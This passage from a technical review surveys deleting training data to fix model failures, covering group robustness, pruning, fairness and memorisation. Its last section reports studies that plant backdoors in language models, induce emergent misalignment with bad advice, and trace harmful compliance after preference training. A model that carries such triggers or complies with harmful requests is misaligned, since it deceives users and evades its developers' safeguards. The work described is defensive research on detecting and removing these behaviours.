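When the failing group is rare, accuracy losses in other groups can lower overall accuracy even if the failing group improves. An engineer might still accept this, because a classifier that is wrong about more than half of the people in one group may be unusable for them, whatever its overall accuracy. But the results for CelebA and MultiNLI are not Pareto improvements, because some groups must have lost accuracy.

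### Balancing groups by random deletion

A simpler repair is to delete examples at random from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. This needs a group label for every training example, and it can discard most of the data. CelebA-Age has 40,000 examples in the majority groups and 10,000 in the minority groups, so balancing them deletes 30,000. D3M deletes far fewer, but still about a fifth to a quarter of the training set. Jain and colleagues give the number as about 10,000 in one place and as 2.4 times fewer than balancing in another, which implies 12,500.

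Despite deleting less, D3M had the higher worst-group accuracy on all four tasks.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balancing by deletion | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| Waterbirds | 57.9 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
| MultiNLI | 67.2 | 67.8 | 76.0 |

On CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds, the two repairs differ by less than two points, so most of D3M's gain there was achievable without choosing individual examples. In Waterbirds, the smallest training group has only 56 photographs, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 224. A network that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet reached 85.5% after training on just those 224.

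On MultiNLI, balancing barely helped the worst group, and balanced accuracy fell from 80.9% to 73.6%. Presumably the language task needs more of the data that balancing discards.

The CelebA-Age experiment also comes close to the rebalancing control that Tanno and colleagues' results lacked. Jain and colleagues deleted increasing numbers of examples by D3M score, at random from the whole training set, or at random from the majority groups. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy rose with far fewer deletions under D3M than under either kind of random deletion. The gain must therefore depend on which majority examples are deleted as well as how many.

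The control is inexact because there are two majority groups, old men and young women. Random deletion removes examples from both in proportion to their size, but D3M may remove examples mostly from one.

### What D3M deleted

CelebA has many extra annotations, such as hair colour and eyeglasses, which the age classifier does not use. Jain and colleagues used them to find which kinds of photograph had the lowest scores. The five lowest-scoring kinds were young people with grey or blond hair, and old people with five o'clock shadow, bushy eyebrows or sideburns.

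The researchers found labelling errors in many of the random photographs they inspected from the lowest-scoring kinds, which suggests that D3M works partly by removing natural label noise. But their example is platinum blond hair annotated as grey, and that error cannot have harmed an age classifier, which trains only on the labels "young" and "old". Unless the age labels were also wrong, these photographs are correctly labelled examples that misled the network, perhaps because pale hair usually belongs to older people.

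Deleting all photographs of these five kinds and retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. This is about 60% of the gain from D3M, which can delete some photographs of a kind and keep others. Balancing achieved almost exactly the same accuracy as deleting all five kinds. The results may be similar because the deletion shrinks the majority as well as removing misleading cases. Old people with sideburns or five o'clock shadow are nearly all men, and old men are one of the two majority groups.

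The experiment does not separate label errors from the other explanations. To separate them, the researchers would need to have people check the age labels of the deleted photographs, then retrain after deleting only the mislabeled ones.

### Finding groups without labels

Engineers often don't know which groups a model fails on. In general, no method can find them from the errors alone, because any set of errors could count as a group. A useful method has to look for groups whose examples have something in common besides the model's errors.

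Jain and colleagues look for validation examples whose predictions depend on different training data. Their variant, AUTO-D3M, works through the classes one at a time:

1. Put the scores $\tau_i(z)$ into a matrix with one row for each validation example and one column for each training example.
2. Find the top principal component, the direction in which the rows differ most.
3. Split the class into two groups by each example's position along that direction. The researchers set the cut so that the group with lower accuracy contains 35% of the class.
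4. Run D3M with these two groups in place of human labels.

AUTO-D3M reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.0% on CelebA-Age, 83.8% on CelebA-Blond, 81.0% on Waterbirds and 75.0% on MultiNLI. These results match D3M's on CelebA-Age and are about six points lower on CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds. For MultiNLI, the researchers looked at several components and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation, so a person who knew the problem helped to find the group.

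They then tried the method on ImageNet, which has no group labels. In seven classes, the top component separated recognisable kinds of image. For example, it separated cooked cauliflowers from raw ones, and photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, that included a person from those that didn't. The researchers sorted the images by hand to measure worst-group accuracy, and repaired one class at a time. The table shows four of the classes.

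| Class (what divides the groups) | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, AUTO-D3M | Worst group, D3M | Overall ImageNet accuracy, ordinary → D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf (red coat) | 22.6 | 39.3 | 52.4 | 63.97 → 63.71 |
| Tench (person present) | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 63.97 → 63.84 |
| Cauliflower (cooked or not) | 63.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 63.97 → 63.70 |
| Strawberry (on a plate or not) | 35.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 | 63.97 → 63.88 |

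Jain and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not significantly affect overall accuracy. The falls are small as percentages, but each repair targets only one class out of 1,000. The test set has 50 images per class, so a fall of 0.26 points means about 130 fewer correct answers. Accuracy on the two groups of red wolves rose by 30 and 8 points, which is at most 15 images. If the fall is real, the repair introduced roughly ten or more errors in other classes for every red wolf image it corrected.

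The fall may not be real. All four comparisons use the same figure for ordinary training, so if that figure was slightly high by chance, it could produce all four losses. But the scoring method could also plausibly have caused a real fall. The scores in this experiment reflected only the target class, so a training image of another animal could score as harmful merely because it made the network less likely to answer "red wolf". Deleting such images would raise accuracy on all red wolves, which did happen, and lower it on animals that resemble them.

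### Deleting the examples that teach a shortcut

D3M deletes training examples that harm accuracy on the worst-performing group. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) asked which training examples teach a network a spurious correlation. They began by planting one, so that they could control which examples contained it.

They trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and measured how hard each training image was, meaning how far the network's output was from the right label early in training. They then drew a vertical line through 100 images of one class, 2% of that class, and trained a new network. They tested it on images of a different class with the same line drawn through them. The line caused almost no errors when the 100 training images were the easiest ones, but when they were the hardest, the network misclassified almost every test image with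 the line.

The same thing happened with text. Mulchandani and Kim added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions in a version of MultiNLI without other negation words, then measured accuracy on test sentences from the other two classes that also contained "never". Accuracy was 67.4% without the added word in training, 55.2% when they added it to the 100 easiest contradictions, and 1.0% when they added it to the 100 hardest.

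This happens because a network soon learns to classify an easy image of a ship from the ship itself, so the loss on that image produces little gradient towards using the line. On a hard image, using the line is the quickest way to lower the loss.

The researchers tested the effect on photographs by deleting training examples. They trained a gender classifier on photographs of 2,500 men with glasses, 2,500 men without glasses and 5,000 women without glasses, and it misclassified many women with glasses. Deleting the hardest 10% of the photographs of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, without a large fall in overall test accuracy. Deleting the easiest 97% of those photographs brought no improvement.

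This result may be compatible with Goel and colleagues' experiment, although the two look like opposites. Their backdoor survived until they had deleted at least 80% of the altered images. Every backdoored image had a label that contradicted the picture, so the model could fit the label easily only by using the white pixels. In effect, all 500 images were hard, and the model learned the shortcut from each one.

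The hardest examples are easy to find without knowing about the glasses. Deleting a small share of the hardest photographs in each class also improved results on photographs of women with glasses. The same method worked on a 15-class image set, where a network confused dog sleds with skis because both appear with snow and trees.

Deleting the hardest examples fails when the shortcut is strong, as in Waterbirds. The background makes most Waterbirds photographs easy to classify, so the hardest ones are mainly birds on the unusual background, which are the examples most needed for training. For such datasets, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to delete only the hardest examples that contain the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, they also make the two classes equal in size.

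| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary → pruned | Mean accuracy, ordinary → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.8 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 92.5 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 → 75.9 | 82.8 → 81.1 |

Unlike balanced accuracy, the mean here weights each group by its share of the original training data. The researchers' university, NC State (2025), announced that the method works "without causing significant adverse effects". Mean accuracy fell modestly on MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds the error rate rose about fourfold, from 1.9% to 7.5%.

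Part of that drop in accuracy may be unavoidable. In the original mix of photographs, the background helps to identify the bird, so a model that stops using it loses a useful clue. The drop matters less if the model will be used on photographs of birds against all kinds of backgrounds.

The Waterbirds results also show how much a gain depends on the starting point. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.9% in Jain and colleagues' experiment but 74.8% in Mulchandani and Kim's, which used a larger network and different training settings. This 17-point difference, which involved no deletion, is more than half of D3M's gain.

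The deletion experiments compare deleting the hardest examples with deleting the same number of the easiest ones, rather than random ones. This is a lenient test because a network depends little on its easiest examples, but it does show that the number of deletions alone doesn't produce the gain.

Retraining from the original starting point is probably essential to these repairs. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two alternatives for making networks forget a planted pattern, using a perfect list of the training examples that contained it. One method continued training on the remaining data for 70 epochs (passes through the data), as many as in the original training. The other subtracted those examples' estimated influence from the network's parameters. After either method, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before on all three datasets.

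### Deleting examples to narrow gaps between groups

Research on algorithmic fairness uses similar rankings for a different goal. It often aims to make a classifier treat groups alike, and this need not fix any errors. One common measure is the demographic parity gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} = \left|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)\right|$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $s$ marks group membership. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 12% of women, the gap is 0.18. The gap does not depend on whether the predictions are correct, so a model can close it by making new mistakes.

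In *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022), Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues ranked training examples by their influence on this gap and cancelled the effect of the 500 most influential. On fresh test data, the gap between men and women in income predictions fell from 0.18 to 0.01. The gap between Black and white Californians in predictions of public health insurance fell from 0.22 to 0.01. In a classifier of toxic online comments, the gap between comments about Muslims and other comments fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

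The researchers shifted these models' parameters in one step, as in a Newton update, instead of retraining. They chose the number of examples and the scaling factor for the shift that gave the smallest gap on validation data. The result shows that a small, targeted change to the parameters can close the gap, but not whether deleting those 500 examples and retraining would do the same.

Sattigeri and colleagues tested five toxicity classifiers built on the language model BERT. Narrowing the demographic parity gap lowered balanced accuracy in all five, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The largest drop was from 57.5% to 55.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so this 2.3-point drop removed nearly a third of that classifier's advantage over guessing.

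In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) deleted training examples and retrained logistic regression models on four datasets: two tables of personal data, a set of face photographs and a set of online comments. Influence estimates are more reliable for logistic regression than for deep networks. Deleting up to 5% of the training examples, chosen by their influence on the demographic parity gap, narrowed the gap considerably, while random deletion did not.

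Chhabra and colleagues also ranked the data by influence on accuracy, which is closer to repairing failures. Deletion raised accuracy by 10% on one of the four datasets, a table of bank customers, and hardly changed it on the other three. They suggest that the models were already about as accurate as logistic regression can be on those three. If so, harmful examples caused few of the remaining errors, and deleting them could not repair much.

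In another experiment, they trained income classifiers on 18,000 Californians from 2014 and tested them on people from a different state (Michigan), a different year (2018), or both. Deleting 600 training examples, ranked using a sample from the new population, made the predictions much fairer. But for plain logistic regression, accuracy did not improve in two of the three cases.

### Label errors do more damage in small groups

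Ordinary label noise may contribute to a failure even when group size seems to explain it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped randomly chosen labels in tabular census and credit data and in a set of online comments, then compared the effects on the largest and smallest demographic groups. They mainly measured calibration error, the difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

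On every dataset, flipping training labels raised the calibration error more in the smallest group than in the largest. Errors in only 5% of the labels significantly affected small groups. The researchers flipped labels at random, so both groups had about the same share of wrong labels. The effect probably differed because a large group still has plenty of correct examples to learn from, while a small one may not.

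Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels did not remove the difference between the groups. Adebayo and colleagues tested three of them on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 in which 30% of the images formed a minority group. Calibration in the majority group stayed stable until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but in the minority group it worsened even when few labels were wrong.

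These results make deletion more promising for small groups, because removing a few mislabeled examples could help such a group noticeably while barely changing average accuracy. They also make the ranking less trustworthy. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped test labels without changing the model, the measured calibration again changed most for the smallest group. In one income-prediction task, errors in 10% of the test labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%.

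D3M uses the validation labels to determine both the weight of each group and the direction of each score. The worst-performing group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 photographs. If seven were mislabeled, those seven would tend to raise the group's loss, and D3M would then give more weight to misleading scores.

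## What general data pruning does to rare groups

Data pruning deletes part of a training set according to a general score for each example, such as how hard the example is to learn. Engineers usually prune to save computation, and they judge the result by average accuracy. They aren't targeting a failure set or failing group, so pruning experiments show how deletion affects inputs that nobody set out to help or protect, and every repair affects such inputs too.

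### Examples that a network must memorise

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, score each training example by how much a network's accuracy on that example depends on having trained on it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in the training set}) - P(h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

Here $h$ is a trained network, and the probabilities are taken over repeated training runs. A score near 0 means the network could have predicted the label from the other examples. A score near 1 means it gets the label right only if it has trained on that example.

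To estimate this for every image, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the 50,000 training images. Measuring it one image at a time would take millions of training runs. Each image is in about 2,800 of the training sets and missing from about 1,200, so the same networks can be used to score every image. If 95% of the networks that trained on an image label it correctly, and 15% of the others do, its score is 0.80. They also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet.

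About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Deleting them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for deleting the same number at random. That difference is small for a third of the data, but the damage from losing memorised images can be very concentrated. Feldman and Zhang looked for test images on which accuracy rose by at least 15 points when the training set included a particular memorised image of the same class.

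| Dataset | Test images that depend on a memorised training image | Share of the test set | Number that depend on only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then deleted all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 dependent test images, about 9% of the test set, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

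Feldman's earlier theory predicts this. A class such as "bee" contains many kinds of image, a few common and most rare. A common kind has hundreds of training examples, so deleting any one of them has little effect. A rare kind may have a single example, and deleting it leaves the network with no other example of that kind to learn from. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, so they reflect how people collected the dataset more than they reflect rare kinds. But over 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these were similar-looking images from different sources.

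The MNIST row matters for the repair experiments because handwritten digits vary so little that few test images depend on any one training image. Tanno and colleagues deleted a third of their 3,000 MNIST images without reported harm to the remaining set, even though a sample that small probably had a larger share of one-of-a-kind images than the full dataset. A deletion list of that length could do more damage on more varied data.

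Retraining only the final layer of a network would hide most of this damage, because the features it uses already contain what the network memorised from the full dataset. When Feldman and Zhang trained new final layers on features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks.

### Why rare examples resemble label errors

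Two training images might both be labelled "bee", although one shows a bee from an unusual angle and the other shows a mislabelled beetle. Networks trained without these images would give both a different label, while networks trained on them would label both "bee". Both images would therefore get a memorisation score near 1. The high-scoring images that Feldman and Zhang inspected were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled cases.

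The bee helps the network recognize other bees seen from that angle, while the beetle may teach it to call other beetles bees. An engineer can observe this difference only with test images of the same kinds, and there may be none. If a kind of image makes up one in 50,000 inputs, a test set of 10,000 has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

The same problem affects the score Koh and Liang used to find flipped spam labels, which measures an example's influence on its own loss. Memorisation is a version of that score that uses accuracy instead of loss. Koh and Liang's score worked well on the emails because 10% of the labels were wrong. In a cleaner dataset, more of the top-ranked examples would be rare and correct.

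### Pruning by difficulty

Thousands of training runs are too many for everyday use. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed a cheaper measure of difficulty called EL2N:

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

The vector $p(x)$ contains the probabilities that a network gives to each class after a few passes through the data, and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. If there are three classes and the first is the label, probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) give a score of 0.12, and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give 1.21. Paul and colleagues average the score over ten networks.

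Paul and colleagues delete the examples with the lowest scores and keep the hard ones. On CIFAR-10 they could delete half of the training set without losing accuracy. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) confirmed the original paper's results overall, except for a related score computed before training. When Paul and colleagues deleted much more, accuracy dropped sharply. They suspect that a training set containing only the hardest examples leaves out whole subpopulations.

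When Paul and colleagues kept only 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the hardest images, those with the highest scores, and more after they randomised 10% of the labels. Some of the highest-scoring images have wrong labels, but others show objects at odd angles or against unusual backgrounds. Paul and colleagues advise caution about excluding high-scoring images without a validation set, because one of them may be the only example of its subpopulation.

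In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) show in a simple mathematical model and on CIFAR-10 that keeping the hardest examples works better than random pruning when data are plentiful but worse when they are scarce, because a network with little data first needs the ordinary cases. On ImageNet, they deleted the 20% of images with the lowest memorisation scores. The correct label was then among the network's top five guesses for 90.7% of test images, compared with 89.9% after random deletion and 90.8% with no deletion. Feldman and Zhang's results show that deleting the most memorised images instead reduces accuracy more than random deletion does.

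It is less clear whether EL2N can stand in for memorisation. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between the two on CIFAR-100, while Sorscher and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.7 on ImageNet.

### How pruning widens the gaps between classes

*DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested five pruning methods on several image datasets and measured accuracy separately for each class. Dynamic Uncertainty was among the best methods by average accuracy but among the worst by accuracy on the weakest class. It keeps the examples on which the network's confidence fluctuates most during training. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, some classes had no images left, and the most heavily pruned classes were those the original network already classified poorly. A plausible reason is that the network's confidence also stays steady on images it never learns, so the method discards them.

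Random pruning is a strong baseline, especially when most of the data is removed. On CIFAR-100, one of the stronger pruning methods had lower average accuracy than random pruning once more than 60% of the images were removed. Random pruning keeps the classes in proportion and leaves a mixture of easy and hard examples in each.

Vysogorets and colleagues use a model of two equally common classes on a line to explain why random deletion within classes can also help the weaker one. Class 0 is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and class 1 on +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of class 0 and 12.1% of class 1. Moving the threshold to −1/3 makes both error rates 9.1%, and any other threshold would give one class a higher error rate. Randomly deleting half of class 0 before training moves the learned threshold to −1/3.

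Deleting the easiest examples, those closest to the centre of their class, also removes more of class 0, because its examples are packed more tightly. But the threshold stays almost where it was, because its best position depends on how many examples of each class lie near it, and the deleted examples lie elsewhere. Random deletion, by contrast, removes examples from every part of a class, including near the threshold.

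The pruning method DRoP sets how many examples to keep from each class in proportion to the class's error rate on validation data, then deletes the rest at random. Suppose an engineer wants to keep half the data from two classes of 500 images, with error rates of 10% and 40%. DRoP keeps 100 images from the first class and 400 from the second. Deleting half of CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the weakest class from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6%.

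Light pruning can help weak classes even without quotas. Vysogorets and colleagues cite a finding by Pote and colleagues (2023) that the weakest classes do better when EL2N pruning keeps 80% to 90% of the data than with the full dataset. In their own experiments, methods without DRoP quotas also tended to reach their highest worst-class accuracy in that range. Here too, pruning probably helps by rebalancing the classes, since the easiest examples come mostly from the easiest classes.

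Sorscher and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. They kept 80% of ImageNet according to each of three scores and compared accuracy class by class. Accuracy hardly changed for most of the 1,000 classes, but it fell slightly more for those that were hardest for the original network. Their main ImageNet experiments also guaranteed each class at least half of the images it would have kept if every class had shrunk equally. They added this floor because every score they tested made the class sizes more unequal, whether they deleted easy or hard images, and the pruned networks did worse without it. The small effect is therefore weak evidence about pruning without a floor.

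The damage can be large. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) measured average and worst-class accuracy for several pruning methods. The table shows two of its tests, one on ImageNet with half of the images deleted and one on an iNaturalist dataset of 13 broad categories with 90% deleted.

| Method | ImageNet average | ImageNet worst class | iNaturalist average | iNaturalist worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
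| No deletion | 84.5 | 20.7 | 83.6 | 69.7 |
| CCS (spreads the selection over all difficulty levels) | 74.8 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 56.6 |
| TDDS (scores examples over the course of training) | 78.8 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 0.0 |
| DRoP | 71.8 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 65.1 |
| Random subset, redrawn every epoch | 84.3 | 19.3 | 70.3 | 0.7 |
| RCAP | 84.4 | 24.0 | 83.0 | 68.5 |

DRoP's failure on ImageNet is surprising because the method, which Hassan and colleagues call MetriQ, is meant to protect the weakest class. The cause may be its formula, which gives a quota of zero to any class with no validation errors, so DRoP deletes all of that class's training images. With 1,000 classes and a small validation sample for each, this could easily happen to many of them. It would also explain why average accuracy barely fell further, to 70.2%, when Hassan and colleagues deleted 90% of the images. Setting a minimum size for each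 class would prevent DRoP from deleting whole classes.

The random method did well on ImageNet, where the classes are nearly equal in size. On iNaturalist, the largest category has 196,613 photographs and the smallest has 381, so a random tenth contains about 38 from the smallest. Sampling in proportion to class size therefore leaves very few examples of a class that was already small. RCAP avoids this by giving a larger share of the subset to classes with a high total loss. Like the random method, it draws a new subset every epoch, so neither method permanently deletes any example. Their results show that training on less data at a time need not harm rare classes, but they don't show that permanent deletion is safe.

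### Groups within a class

High accuracy on a class can still hide a failing group within it. Hassan and colleagues report 90.3% accuracy for the worst group in Waterbirds without deletion, but they apparently counted only land birds and water birds as groups. When Jain and colleagues counted each combination of bird type and background as a group, accuracy for the worst group was 57.9%.

In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) pruned ten datasets with known spurious correlations, keeping the classes balanced. The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of them after training on 40% of the data, chosen at random or by EL2N score.

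| Dataset | Random | Hardest kept | Easiest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 |

Keeping the easiest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than random selection on nine of the ten datasets. As in Mulchandani and Kim's Waterbirds experiment, the exceptions to the spurious correlation tend to be hard examples, so this selection discards them. It helped only on CelebA, where hair-colour annotations are often doubtful and the hardest photographs may therefore include many label errors.

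Keeping the hardest examples worked better than random selection on six datasets and worse on three. The advantage disappeared when the selection was small, at around 10% of Waterbirds and 40% of MetaShift and CivilComments. On Waterbirds and a dataset of car photographs, Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of images from each group. Choosing the hardest images within each group still worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse, so the number of rare examples does not fully explain the results. The hardest members of a rare group may be mislabelled or too unusual to teach the network much about the rest of that group.

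Average accuracy was a poor indicator of worst-group accuracy. Some models trained on 10% of Waterbirds had similar averages but very different worst-group accuracies. Even when examples were deleted at random, worst-group accuracy fell much faster than the average as the training set shrank. Deleting a random 90% of Waterbirds would leave about six of the 56 photographs in its smallest group.

There is less evidence from text. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024), deleting the hardest 5% to 25% of the training texts, as measured by EL2N, gave about the same overall performance as deleting texts at random. Deleting easy texts made the class sizes more unequal. These overall scores do not show which kinds of sexist text the models missed.

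### Which deletions are risky, and how to check them

Deleting hard or highly memorised examples without checking their labels poses the greatest risk to rare groups. Some of these examples are mislabelled, but others are the only training examples of their kind. A list chosen for repair can contain both, and if accuracy fell on only a few unusual kinds of input, average accuracy on the remaining set would barely change. Deleting easy examples is less risky if the deletion is light and every class keeps a minimum number. Heavy deletion of any kind puts groups that are already small at risk.

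Overall accuracy is a poor check on whether pruning has harmed rare groups. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) recommends also looking at mean class accuracy, because pruning can change the balance between classes and improve one measure at the expense of the other. But mean class accuracy still misses harm to rare kinds of examples within a class, such as those affected by Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 deletions.

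A better check is to look for held-out inputs that resemble each deleted example that people judge to be correctly labelled, whether or not the original model got those inputs right. The engineer would then compare accuracy on them before the deletion, after it, and after deleting the same number of examples at random instead. With 50 such inputs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points, so only a large loss would stand out. With 500 inputs, it is about 2 points. If no similar inputs exist, the engineer has to collect some or keep the example, because no test on the existing data could show that deleting it is safe.

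## Deletion and retraining in language models

Language models often fail by behaving in unwanted ways, such as helping with a harmful request or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, rather than by choosing a wrong label as a classifier does. Researchers measure how often the behaviour occurs on a fixed set of prompts before and after deletion. To check whether the repair harmed the model elsewhere, they test its general ability, for example with school mathematics problems, instead of rechecking its accuracy on a remaining set of examples.

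Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a huge collection of text, and some developers add mid-training on more selective material such as code and worked reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning then uses example conversations. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the accepted responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

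Repeating every stage of training would cost too much for most researchers, so they usually delete data from one of the later stages and rerun only that stage. The model keeps what it learned in earlier stages. In 2026 experiments of this kind, deletion almost eliminated some behaviours and had no visible effect on others.

### Deleting a planted backdoor

Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, by fine-tuning it on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. In 500 of them, a marker appeared in a particular context, such as a question headed "Review Set", and the answer was wrong. About 500 others had the same marker in a different context, such as a question headed "Practice Set", and the right answer. Ranking examples by the marker alone would therefore not separate the backdoor examples from the harmless ones.

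When the marker appeared in the activating context, the fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of the test questions. Li and colleagues ranked the training examples by their influence on this behaviour, deleted the top 500 and retrained the model. The table shows some of their rankings.

| Ranking | Poisoned examples deleted | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5.3% |
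| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 50% | 56.3% |
| GradSim, answer logit | 22% | 79.5% |
| Random deletion | 11% | 80.9% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

Accuracy on clean questions changed by less than one point in every case. The best rankings matched the noise-removal reference, even though one of them left about 126 poisoned examples in the data. As in Goel and colleagues' image experiments, finding only a small share of the poisoned examples did not help. When TracIn used the loss on the whole response, results varied widely across the three runs (a standard deviation of 35 points), so the backdoor probably disappeared in some runs and survived in others.

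The loss on the whole response worked less well because it averaged over the tokens of the explanation as well as the answer, and the poison changed only the answer. In a separate test, Li and colleagues attached mismatched explanations to some examples, and there the loss on the explanation identified the bad data better than the loss on the answer did.

These rankings also depended on a query that showed the backdoor working. Li and colleagues measured detection by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one. The best ranking scored 0.87 when the query contained the marker in its activating context and the planted answer. When they removed the marker or replaced the planted answer with the correct one, no ranking based on a loss, logit or margin scored above 0.31.

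The approach may also work less well on other models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest included only 47% of the poisoned ones, so deleting them could easily leave the backdoor in place.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution in language models, also found that results depend on the task. It tests methods on filtering toxic and biased data and on tracing facts to training examples. No method did best on every task, and simple baselines that do not estimate influence were sometimes good enough.

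### Deleting bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, used this effect to check several ranking methods before applying them to ordinary data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

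EK-FAC approximates the inverse-Hessian influence formula for large networks. Two other methods use activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. The first, called the activation method, looks for documents on which training changed these values in the same direction as it did on prompts that elicit the behaviour. The second, the probe, is a linear classifier trained to recognise the behaviour from activations. The last method uses another language model as a judge to score each document.

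| Ranking | Bad-advice examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge probably did best because the bad advice was easy to recognise. EK-FAC found more of it than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. This suggests that some examples of bad advice do more harm than others.

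In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, only on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The researchers deleted 20% of the examples and retrained, repeating the training 12 times for each way of choosing which examples to delete. Deleting the most influential examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while random deletion barely changed it. Deleting the least influential examples raised it to almost 55%.

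The ranking was therefore informative, but deletion repaired little because the remaining examples had much the same effect. A random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, was enough to bring misalignment back to its full level, and even the least influential 5% produced a misalignment rate of about 20%. The examples may differ partly in how well they teach the career advice itself, since models that Paulo and colleagues trained on only the least influential 20% also gave less bad advice about careers.

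Influence scores helped most when they came from the model being repaired, though scores from other models also helped. An engineer who saves compute by ranking the examples with a different model should therefore expect a weaker repair.

*Concept Influence* (2026) used the same kind of test, deleting the most influential examples to make a model less "evil" and the least influential to make it more "evil". It compared four attribution methods, and its own method gave the best results on every dataset.

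In Rosser and Lee's mixture, the judge missed 163 examples of bad advice, which had no measurable effect among 5,837 harmless conversations. Paulo and colleagues' 295 examples had no harmless data to counteract them. The two studies may also differ in their models and kinds of advice, but the comparison suggests that the effect of a leftover example depends on the data around it.

### Harmful compliance in real preference data

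Planted sources show whether a ranking can find a known cause. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied a failure that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B usually refused harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO it complied with many of them if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. In one example, the model wrote a false rumour about a competitor in 95% of attempts with the word limit and in none without it.

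Their ranking compares two changes in the model's activations. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activations when the model reads prompt $x$ and response $y$. For 150 prompts that showed the failure, they subtracted the activations for the response before DPO from those for the response after it, and averaged the differences into one vector $v$. The score of a preference pair with prompt $x_i$, accepted response $y_i^{+}$ and rejected response $y_i^{-}$ is then

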